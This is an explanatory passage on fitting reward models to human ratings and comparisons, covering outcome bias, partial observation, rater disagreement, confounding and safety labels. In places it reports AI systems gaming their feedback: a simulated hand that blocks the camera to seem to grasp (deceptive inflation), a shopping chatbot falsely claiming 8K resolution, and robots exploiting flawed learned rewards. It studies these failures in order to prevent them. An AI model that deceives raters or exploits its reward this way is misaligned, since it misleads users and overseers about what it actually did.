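A reward model fitted to such ratings can learn to prefer the worse conduct. Suppose raters give every successful coffee delivery an extra 1.1 points, the gap that Aiyer and colleagues measured. A careful policy deserves 1.0 for its conduct but succeeds in only 60% of attempts, because the person has sometimes left before the cup arrives. A hurried policy deserves 0.6 and always succeeds. The careful policy's average rating is 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.66, and the hurried policy's is 0.6 + 1.1 = 1.70. The reward model therefore scores the hurried policy higher, even though every rater would prefer the careful policy's conduct if they didn't know the result. If the designer also adds an outcome reward, success counts twice, because the ratings already include it.

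Raters may also penalise dangerous shortcuts only slightly. If cutting past someone's shoulder causes a collision once in 20 attempts, and each collision lowers the rating by 1.1 points, collisions lower the average rating by only 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055 points. Any further penalty has to come from raters who object to the shortcut even when nothing goes wrong.

When the data record the outcome, a designer can give it to the reward model as a separate input, estimate how much it affects the ratings and leave that effect out of the conduct score. This works only if the data include similar conduct with different outcomes.

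Judge models have a related problem. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) examined cases in which a judge model and human annotators disagreed about whether an agent in a bargaining game had acted consistently with its assigned beliefs. The annotators looked at the agent's reasoning, while the judge model's verdict often followed the final decision. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had 11 language models write a lesson after the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. The models chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of later runs with that lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead. An instruction to judge the decision by the information available beforehand reduced this only to 7.5%.

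Hiding the outcome prevents this bias, but it can also hide evidence. Baron and Hershey gave their participants all the relevant facts, so the outcome added no further evidence, but raters of AI agents often lack those facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from customers, simulated by a language model, who had not yet found out whether the product suited them. During training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the raters saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving their ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together. A study with human participants also favoured this second method.

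### Partial view

The shopping customers couldn't check the chatbot's claims because they didn't have the product data. A rater watching a video has a similar problem when something important is out of sight. For example, OpenAI's simulated hand could appear to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera. Suppose raters who can't see the object think there is a 70% chance that the hand is holding it, and a policy that reaches for the object in full view succeeds in 60% of attempts. Raters would value that policy at 0.6 on average. They would value a policy that blocks the camera at 0.7, even though it never grasps anything, so training would favour it.

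Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let *G*(*τ*) be the true value of a trajectory *τ*. The rater sees only an observation *o*(*τ*), such as the camera image, and assigns a probability *B*(*τ*′ | *o*(*τ*)) to each trajectory *τ*′ that could have produced it. The rater's estimate of the value is then

*G*ₒ(*τ*) = Σ *B*(*τ*′ | *o*(*τ*)) *G*(*τ*′)

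where the sum runs over all possible trajectories *τ*′. If raters choose between trajectories according to these estimates, training maximises the average of *G*ₒ instead of the average of *G*.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy isn't the best one, it must go wrong in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, as the hand that blocks the camera does. In *overjustification*, the policy reduces raters' doubts but does the task worse as a result. A coffee robot would do this if it stopped at every doorway to show that the cup was still full, and so delivered the coffee cold.

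The learned policy looks at least as good to raters as the best policy, but its true value is lower, so the gap between its estimated and true value must be larger. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The learned policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

If designers know what raters can see and how they infer the rest, they can build this into the reward model. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values. In other cases, two different sets of values would lead to the same feedback, so collecting more wouldn't help.

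Automated raters can have a partial view too. In the surgical data used by Hu and colleagues, the model that received only motion data often raised its score when a surgeon pulled the needle through, apparently because the pull was smooth. The video model lowered its score at the same moments, when the tissue was often visibly stretched. Even with full video, a rater who looks only at dexterity can misjudge an operation, because a surgeon can make a neat cut in the wrong place. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal. The main cause was mistaking one duct for another in 97% of cases and poor technical skill in only 3%.

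Better cameras and more informative data would help with these cases. However, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can make raters more likely to approve bad work.

### Noise, expertise and standards

Raters can disagree even when they see the same thing. Annotators don't always agree about driving, and software maintainers who reviewed patches that had already been merged accepted only 68% of them. The right way to handle disagreement depends on its cause.

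Some of the disagreement is noise. A rater who is tired, distracted or judging a close case may give a different answer the next time. Researchers can measure this noise by showing people the same clip twice, and reduce it by averaging several people's scores. If each person's scores vary around their usual verdict with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average of ten people's scores has a standard deviation of about 0.25. With a single rater, as in the data used by Hu and colleagues, a model may learn that person's habits as well as the quality of the stitching.

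Averaging doesn't help if the raters don't know what to look for. *RAUL* (2026) describes earlier work on videos of ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin camera into the urinary tract. Crowd ratings of these videos correlated poorly with experts' ratings, and a larger crowd would have made the same mistakes more consistently. The experts may also have been wrong, because reviewing the videos by hand had not reliably distinguished skilled surgeons from less skilled ones. When two groups of raters disagree, comparing ratings with later complications, as was done in Michigan, can show which group's ratings are more informative.

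A detailed scale can make experts more consistent. Mascagni and colleagues describe how researchers built one for COLOR III, a trial of rectal cancer surgery. They identified 101 variations in how 16 expert surgeons performed the operation, then used four rounds of surveys to reach agreement on 83 tasks. The final scale covers nine steps, each scored for exposure, execution, the quality of the result and adverse events. Its reliability coefficient was 0.883, where 1 would mean that scores varied only because performances differed.

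Other disagreements reflect different standards. Someone who walks with a stick and someone late for a meeting may want a robot in the corridor to move at different speeds. Both can see the robot clearly and understand the risks, and each can give the same answer every time they are asked. Stable answers that differ between groups are a sign of this kind of disagreement, and giving raters more training or clearer video won't remove it.

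### Averaging opposite tastes

Suppose half the people in an office want the coffee robot to move briskly and half want it to move slowly. They score three speeds out of 10:

| Speed | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A reward model trained on these ratings learns their averages, so it ranks medium speed last, although that is the only speed nobody hates. The robot will suit one half of the office perfectly and the other half not at all. If the group that prefers brisk movement grows to 55% of the office, the average rating for brisk movement rises to 5.5 and the robot will always move briskly.

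Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer a brisk robot, scoring it 6 and a slow one 5. The other 40% are afraid of the brisk robot, and score it 0 and the slow one 10. The slow robot's average score is much higher, at 7.0 compared with 3.6. But if people always choose the robot they prefer, the brisk one wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

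In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this result. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. With hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Raters, like voters in other elections, can gain from misreporting their preferences.

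The proposed remedy is to learn a distribution of possible scores for each behaviour. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels. The predicted chance that a rater prefers behaviour *a* to behaviour *b* is the chance that a score drawn from *a*'s distribution exceeds one drawn from *b*'s. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the raters' choices.

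If the office example also includes a delivery that everyone scores 8 and a spill that everyone scores 2, brisk movement wins half of its comparisons with each. A wide distribution of scores can explain this, but a single score cannot, because it would have to equal both 8 and 2. Medium speed always beats the spill and always loses to the delivery, which fits a narrow distribution around 4. A cautious designer can rank the three speeds by the low end of their distributions, which puts medium first.

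Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model had no information about which raters had judged which, but the distributions it learned still showed the conflict between the two criteria. Ranking answers by the low end of their distributions also made the reward model less likely to prefer a harmful answer to a prompt written to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

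A wide distribution of scores shows that raters disagree, but not why. They may have different standards, or the group may include both experts and novices. Ranking by the low end of the distribution also gives a lot of influence to the raters who give the lowest scores. This is sensible if they are afraid of being knocked over, but less so if they misread the instructions.

### Preferences and norms

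In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the target of alignment. A preference shows that someone would choose one behaviour over another, but not why, or whether the reason should count. A rater may prefer the brisk robot only because they will never share a corridor with it. The authors also argue that people's values may not fit on one scale. Someone may have no settled view of how many late coffees they would accept to avoid frightening one colleague, but if forced to choose they will still give an answer, and the reward model will be fitted to it. The authors propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

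In surgery, common practice can differ from the recommended standard. Guidelines recommend that surgeons removing a gallbladder first expose the anatomy in a particular way, called the critical view of safety, to avoid cutting the bile duct. Mascagni and colleagues cite video audits in which surgeons achieved this view correctly in only 9% to 16% of operations. A model trained on typical operations, or on the judgements of raters used to seeing them, could learn to skip this step.

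Raters can judge work against a standard instead of reporting their own preferences. The BASALT organisers asked whether a player had harmed the village, and surgeons can score respect for tissue whether or not they like a colleague's style. This answers much of the objection to learning from human judgements, provided that raters understand the standard and don't fall back on what they like.

Negotiated standards also need examples, because a written agreement will leave out implicit norms, and only judgements of particular cases can fill those gaps. Negotiation still leaves the problem of combining different views, because someone has to choose the negotiators and decide what happens if they can't agree. But it makes those choices visible, whereas they go unnoticed when a reward model averages the raters' judgements.

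The COLOR III trial used both approaches. Experts agreed on the standard, and assessors applied it to videos. Surgeons had to reach a minimum score before they could take part, a requirement that comparisons alone can't express.

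## Fitting a reward model to the judgements

Comparisons can't express a minimum score because the usual way of learning from them uses only the difference between two scores. Christiano and colleagues used this method to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and most later work changes one part of it.

### From a choice to a score

For each step of a clip, a neural network takes the agent's observation *o* and action *a* and predicts a reward *r̂*(*o*, *a*). The clip's score *R* is the sum of these predictions. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the scores of two clips into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

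*P* = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)] = *σ*(*R*₁ − *R*₂)

Here *σ* is again the S-shaped logistic function. If the two clips have equal scores, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the first clip's score rises further above the second's.

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices more probable. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

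loss = −*μ*₁ log *P* − *μ*₂ log(1 − *P*)

If the rater chose the first clip, *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0. If the rater chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that the rater couldn't compare.

For example, a rater might compare two clips of a robot successfully delivering coffee. In the first clip the robot goes around someone's chair, and the model's predictions add up to 2.0. In the second it squeezes past the chair, and they add up to 1.0. The model then gives the first clip a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, of being chosen. If the rater chooses it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31.

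If the rater chose the first clip, the slope of the loss is −(1 − *P*) with respect to *R*₁ and +(1 − *P*) with respect to *R*₂. Training moves each score against its slope, so *R*₁ rises and *R*₂ falls by the same amount. The table shows one such update, applied directly to *R*₁ and *R*₂ with a step size of 1.

| Rater's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | New sums | New probability | New loss |
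|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the chair | 0.73 | 0.31 | 2.27 and 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Squeezes past | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.27 and 1.73 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

An unexpected answer moves the scores further, in this case far enough to reverse their order. In a real system, the update changes the network's weights instead of the sums. The scores of similar clips therefore move too, which lets a few hundred answers supply rewards for a whole training run.

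If four raters judge the same pair and three prefer the first clip, the loss is lowest when *P* is 0.75, which corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. If all four prefer it, a larger lead always lowers the loss, so something else has to stop the scores from growing. Christiano and colleagues used regularisation, which penalises large network weights. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption changes the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so one careless click adds at most about 3.0 to the loss.

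Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves *P* unchanged when the clips are equally long, so the new reward fits the comparisons just as well. The constant doesn't change which behaviour is best if every attempt lasts the same time, but it can if the attempt ends when the robot arrives. A robot that loses 1 point per step will hurry. If every reward rises by 2, it earns 1 point per step and does best by never delivering the coffee. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that this problem is partly why researchers so often make all attempts the same length.

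### Which actions earned the verdict

One verdict covers every action in a clip, and researchers call the problem of finding which actions mattered *credit assignment*. A single update helps little with this, because the clip's score is a plain sum over its steps, so the loss has the same slope for each one. In the example, every step of the preferred clip gets the same upward push of 0.27, whether the robot was steering around the chair or crossing an empty floor. Only other comparisons can separate the two. Empty floor appears in both winning and losing clips, so its pushes tend to cancel, while steering around people appears mostly in winning clips.

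With few comparisons, this sorting may hardly happen. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the rewards that a standard model predicted within clips of a simulated robot closing a box. The predictions were almost flat, although the true reward varied a lot. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say stops pushing the two clips' totals apart once the preferred clip's total is slightly ahead. In fact the push only weakens, as the 0.27 in the example shows, but a weak push may not be enough to pick out the important steps.

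Their remedy uses a demonstration by an expert. For each step *t* of a clip, the method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance *d*ₜ between them. It then gives the step a weight

*w*ₜ = exp(−*d*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(−*d*ₖ/*τ*)

where the sum runs over all steps *k* in the clip and *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. The clip's score becomes Σ *w*ₜ *r̂*ₜ. With *τ* = 1 and three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Using one demonstration and 100 preference labels, the method averaged 62% success over eight simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 45% for the standard model. On the box task it succeeded 47% of the time, and the standard model 2%.

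Those figures measure outcomes, and the method may work less well for conduct. If a delivery loses a comparison because the robot brushed someone's shoulder, that step decided the verdict, but the method gives it the smallest weight because it is the least like anything the expert did.

Other methods take the weights from a neural network's attention, the network's estimate of how much each part of its input matters. Preference Transformer, which taught Hopper a double backflip, does this inside the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that its predicted rewards varied more within a clip but still differed substantially from the true ones, and the method averaged only 34% on their eight tasks. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention from a separate model that predicts what will happen next, and steers more of a clip's predicted reward towards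 the steps that mattered most for that prediction. A step can matter for the prediction without being good or bad, so the method uses attention only as a guide alongside the ordinary loss. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) similarly uses attention in language models to divide one reward for a whole answer among its parts.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) mentions a simpler solution, showing raters shorter clips. But these often end before the consequences of an action appear, so raters have to imagine what happens next.

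### Reward or regret

The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip containing more reward. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the driving in the second.

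Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best available behaviour, a quantity called *regret*. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the most total reward an agent can expect from situation *s* onwards, and let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the most it can expect if it first takes action *a*. The regret of a segment is

regret = Σ [*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Each term is the amount of expected reward that one action gives away. The best action gives away nothing. The two accounts then predict different probabilities that a rater prefers segment 1:

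- **Reward:** *P* = *σ*(*R*₁ − *R*₂)
- **Regret:** *P* = *σ*(regret₂ − regret₁)

When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment simplifies to *V*\*(start) − [*R* + *V*\*(end)]. Suppose a coffee robot is five steps from the person waiting and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the person, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the reward account gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret account therefore gives the first clip a probability of *σ*(4), or about 0.98.

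The accounts also differ on risk. Suppose a safe route is worth 0 and a shortcut loses 10 points half the time and gains *g* points the other half. The shortcut is worth 0.5 on average if *g* is 11, and −0.5 if *g* is 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward will rank a lucky shortcut first, the safe route second and an unlucky shortcut third in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers whether the robot should take the shortcut. Someone who judges by regret will prefer both shortcut clips to the safe one when *g* is 11, and the safe one to both when *g* is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies; answers based on reward sometimes don't.

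To see which account describes people better, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game and its rewards, which were presented as sums of money. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret account predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the reward account and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so the regret account's advantage is clear but small. When there were few preferences to learn from, policies trained with the regret account came close to the best possible score more often than those trained with the reward account. With large datasets, both accounts did well.

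Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one account or the other in the same game. Showing people each clip's total reward or its regret moved their answers towards that measure, as did teaching them to calculate it. When people learned the calculation in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in reward had a significant effect. Even then, their answers fitted the reward account less well than untrained people's answers fitted the regret account.

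The wording of the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging by something like regret. The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people per group.

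Regret has drawbacks as a model of raters. It assumes that they can recognise the best available behaviour, which is doubtful for surgery or unfamiliar software. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires raters to know how the environment works, and proposes a compromise in which they only need to know what tends to happen under the policy they are judging. Regret also leaves out luck, which affects the judgements of raters with outcome bias. Finally, regret is harder to compute, because the best available behaviour changes whenever the learned reward does.

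People may also misjudge risks. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that people give too much weight to rare bad events, while most reward learning assumes they weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. If a rater treats a 1-in-20 chance of collision as 1 in 10, a standard model will estimate that they mind collisions twice as much as they do. In preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, a model that accounted for this distortion recovered the preferences of risk-sensitive users much better.

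*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead, so they can judge two passages differently even when both have earned the same reward so far.

Neither formula determines what the reward includes. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true total reward shown above it for close cases. For some pairs, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total, because motion that earns a high reward can look clumsy or indirect. A model that assumes people judge by the true reward, or by regret calculated from it, would treat those choices as mistakes, although they may be the most useful evidence of how people judge the way a task is carried out.

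### Learning the wrong quality

Careful robots may also succeed more often, and then it is hard to infer from the raters' choices which of the two qualities they liked. A very simple reward model might score a clip as *a* × success + *b* × gentleness, where each quality is either 0 or 1. If every comparison sets a gentle success against a rough failure, the gap between the scores is always *a* + *b*. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all predict that raters will choose the gentle success with a probability of 0.88, so they all have the same loss. But the model with weights (2, 0) gives a gentle success and a rough one the same score. Testing the model on held-back comparisons won't reveal this if they come from the same source as the training comparisons.

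This is *confounding*, in which two possible causes occur together and the data can't separate their effects. It can happen even when the two don't always coincide. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained reward models on chatbot answers that had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preferences from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters, without showing the model either score. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the model correctly predicted 67.8% of new preferences of the same kind, but only 59.7% on answers where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so ordinary data already has the problem.

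A robot's clips also contain features that nobody cares about, and some of these will correlate with the verdicts by chance. Tien, He and colleagues tested how much damage this does in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They made trajectories by mixing a trained policy's actions with random ones, and a program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a robot.

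| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Folded its arm and spun |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Swung the end of its arm in circles |

The feeding robot shows how the error arises. In nearly all the training clips the spoon approached from the front, so a smaller value of "spoon position minus mouth position" meant a better clip. The reward model learned to reward smaller values but not to stop at zero, so it scored a spoon that had passed through to the back of the head above one in the mouth. The learned reward gave the resulting policy an average of 277 points and the properly trained policy 124, so the reward was at fault, not the robot's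 training. The reward model's test accuracy of 97.6% did not reveal the error, because the spoon also approached from the front in the test clips. Optimisation makes such errors worse because it steers the agent towards behaviour that the reward model overvalues.

In these cases, the reward model failed to learn the goal even though the labels were free of human error. Conduct is probably harder to learn, because it often depends on smaller differences between clips and raters disagree about it more. In further tests, Tien and colleagues found that noisy labels or missing information could greatly reduce the robot's performance while the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time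 without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

### Remedies

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose model was misled by an input it needed, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Larger networks didn't reliably help. The scratching robot improved dramatically when its model received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch, but someone had to know that the model was missing this information.

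Two plausible remedies failed. The first was to penalise behaviour unlike the training clips, but the robot learned to exploit the penalty as well. The second was to collect new comparisons as the robot learned, but after 50 rounds the model still had a low test error and the robot still performed badly.

Another approach is to ask raters why they chose a clip. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. A standard reward model chose correctly in 98% of new comparisons of the same kind, but in only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy after the swap fell to 17%, so the model was mostly choosing by colour.

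Their method represents a clip as a list of numbers *φ* and a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", as another list *ψ*. It splits the clip's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason,

*φ*∥ = (*φ* · *ψ* / |*ψ*|²) *ψ*

and a remainder. Training then requires the first part to account for the rater's choice, and the remainder to give both clips the same score. If colour ends up in the remainder, it can no longer explain the choice.

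With reasons, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82%. Some of that gain came from training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, since a model trained on both tasks without reasons reached 60%. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy was still 78%. In a separate test with several reasons per task and a misleading background colour, a looser version of the method scored 79%, compared with 23% for the standard model.

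A program supplied all the choices and reasons in these tests, and real raters may be less reliable. Because of outcome bias, a rater who prefers a delivery that succeeded might sincerely say that it looked smoother. The method would then attribute the effect of success to smoothness.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model to predict people's reasons as well as their preferences. People compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated vehicle driving off-road and marked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The two clips in each pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, so differences in the terrain couldn't explain the choice. Three annotators then judged the paths of the resulting policies without knowing which policy had produced each path.

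| Training of the reward model | Annotators' preference, low weight on learned reward | Annotators' preference, higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% |

Adding annotators' reasons to their preferences helped a lot. But regularisation, which here penalised large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next, did at least as well without the reasons. The vehicle also reached its goal more often under the better-liked methods, so the annotators may partly have been rewarding success.

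For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, such as an answer's length or style, and tries to make the reward insensitive to the second group. Applying this method to conduct would require care, because how an action is carried out may be what raters are judging.

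Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that changing the model helps only to a limited extent, and that researchers should control which comparisons people see. One of their experiments used the chatbot data that Siththaranjan and colleagues had studied, in which people judged helpfulness on one kind of prompt and harmlessness on another. Three model designs scored below 55% when the researchers swapped the prompts. Including some swapped prompts in the training data improved all three, especially the designs intended to separate the two influences.

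In the coffee example, this means collecting gentle failures and rough successes as well as the more common gentle successes and rough failures. Comparing a gentle success with a rough one shows how much raters care about gentleness, because success adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Comparing a gentle success with a gentle failure shows how much they care about success. Researchers may have to create the rarer clips deliberately, for example by blocking a careful robot's path near the end of the task.

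They can also design the scene. *CRED* (2026) combines scene design with counterfactual reasoning to choose informative comparisons. In its user study, people answered six comparisons about a robot arm that was supposed to avoid passing over electronics and, less importantly, to keep its path short. These two aims never conflict on an empty table, but a laptop on the shortest path makes the rater choose between them.

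## Learning which behaviour people regard as unsafe

Safety is harder to learn from comparisons than smoothness or speed. One reason is that researchers can put a laptop in a robot's path to find out how much people care about the laptop, but they can't let the robot run into a person.

Accidents are also rare. If one clip in 1,000 shows a collision, a set of 500 pairwise comparisons has a 37% chance of containing none. A set without collisions provides no direct evidence of how raters judge them for training a reward model.

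When a comparison includes a collision, the rater's choice gives little information about how much the collision matters. Choosing a robot that avoids a person over one that hits them produces the same label as choosing a slightly quicker route over a slower one. Only further comparisons, such as between a slow, safe delivery and a quick one with a collision, could show that the collision matters more than speed.

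### Playing in a learned simulator

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems with a method called DROPJ. The paper tests DROPJ on a car-racing video game seen from above, in which the car should cover as much of the track as possible without driving on the grass.

The method starts with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. The researchers recorded 600 episodes by playing the game themselves. One part of the network compresses each image into 32 numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change. The recordings contain no rewards, so the world model learns how the car moves but not which driving is good.

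A person then plays inside the world model, using the arrow keys and watching the images the model predicts. The player explores freely and drives onto the grass on purpose, which harms nothing. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each provided enough material for the comparisons.

An earlier method, ReQueST, also uses a world model but searches automatically for the most informative clips. Each clip took over three minutes to generate, and the safest version needed 75 of them, so the rater would have spent four hours waiting. The player's clips took five minutes and were more varied. With the same type of feedback, they also led to higher driving scores, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

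After learning a reward from the rater's comparisons, the system drives by planning. It generates many random sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It carries out the first few actions of the sequence with the highest total and then plans again.

None of the reward learning takes place in the real game, whereas an agent trained there by ordinary reinforcement learning spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning to drive. But the world model can only depict accidents that resemble something in its recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest recording harmless versions of accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones, which requires someone to foresee the kind of accident.

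### Recording why a clip lost

The rater watches two clips of 20 steps each and says whether each one is safe. Only if both are safe does the rater say which is better. The answers determine a label *μ*, which replaces the usual 1, 0.5 or 0 in the cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest when *P*, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip, equals *μ*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that fits a label best is therefore

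*R*₁ − *R*₂ = log[*μ* / (1 − *μ*)]

The table shows this gap for each answer, and how far one update moves *R*₁ if *P* starts at 0.5 and the step size is 1.

| Rater's answer | Label | Best-fitting reward gap | First update to *R*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | No limit | +0.50 |
| Both safe, first is better | 0.75 | 1.10 | +0.25 |
| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
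| Both safe, second is better | 0.25 | −1.10 | −0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 | No limit | −0.50 |

An ordinary preference has the same effect as three out of four raters choosing the clip, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches 1.10. A safety judgement keeps widening the gap for as long as training continues, although more and more slowly.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a version of this argument as a proof that the learned reward puts safety first, but it shows only that safety judgements influence the reward model more strongly than ordinary preferences do. The planner may still choose an unsafe option, because ordinary preferences can add up. If each of six safe clips scores 1.10 more than the next, the best scores 5.5 more than the worst. A fast plan that briefly crosses the grass could therefore outscore a slow, safe plan if the rater had seen few comparisons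 of that kind.

The labels also don't show how unsafe a clip is. Two unsafe clips count as equally bad even if one car touches the edge of the grass and the other drives far off the track.

### What the driving experiments found

Asking about safety took little extra time. With 500 comparisons, DROPJ took about 66 minutes of the rater's time, compared with 62 for an otherwise similar method that recorded only preferences and ties.

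The car learned to drive better from comparisons than from the same amount of time spent labelling single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. But comparisons without the safety questions didn't clearly make it safer. In ten test drives, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, because it slowed down for corners. The DROPJ car also scored significantly lower than the car trained on preferences and ties. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that plain preferences may suit a real race and DROPJ a city centre.

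They also varied the labels to check that these caused the improvement. Moving the safety label closer to 1 reduced the time the car spent on the grass, whatever label they used for ordinary preferences. When they lowered the ordinary label from 0.75 to 0.6, the car went onto the grass slightly more often, probably because it drove worse in general. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, so the model learns less about how to drive.

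Mistakes in the safety answers harmed DROPJ's performance much more than other mistakes. Its driving score fell only a little when the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked with about 10% errors but failed above 15%.

A second person judged 600 comparisons as a check. Where both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the other pairs. People may therefore agree more about which driving is unsafe than about which safe driving is best. However, either person could skip a comparison, so the 2% figure leaves out many hard cases. Only one person answered another 32 pairs with an unsafe clip. The second person was more lenient about driving near the edge of the road, and the car trained on that person's answers drove closer to the edge,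 though it never left the road in testing.

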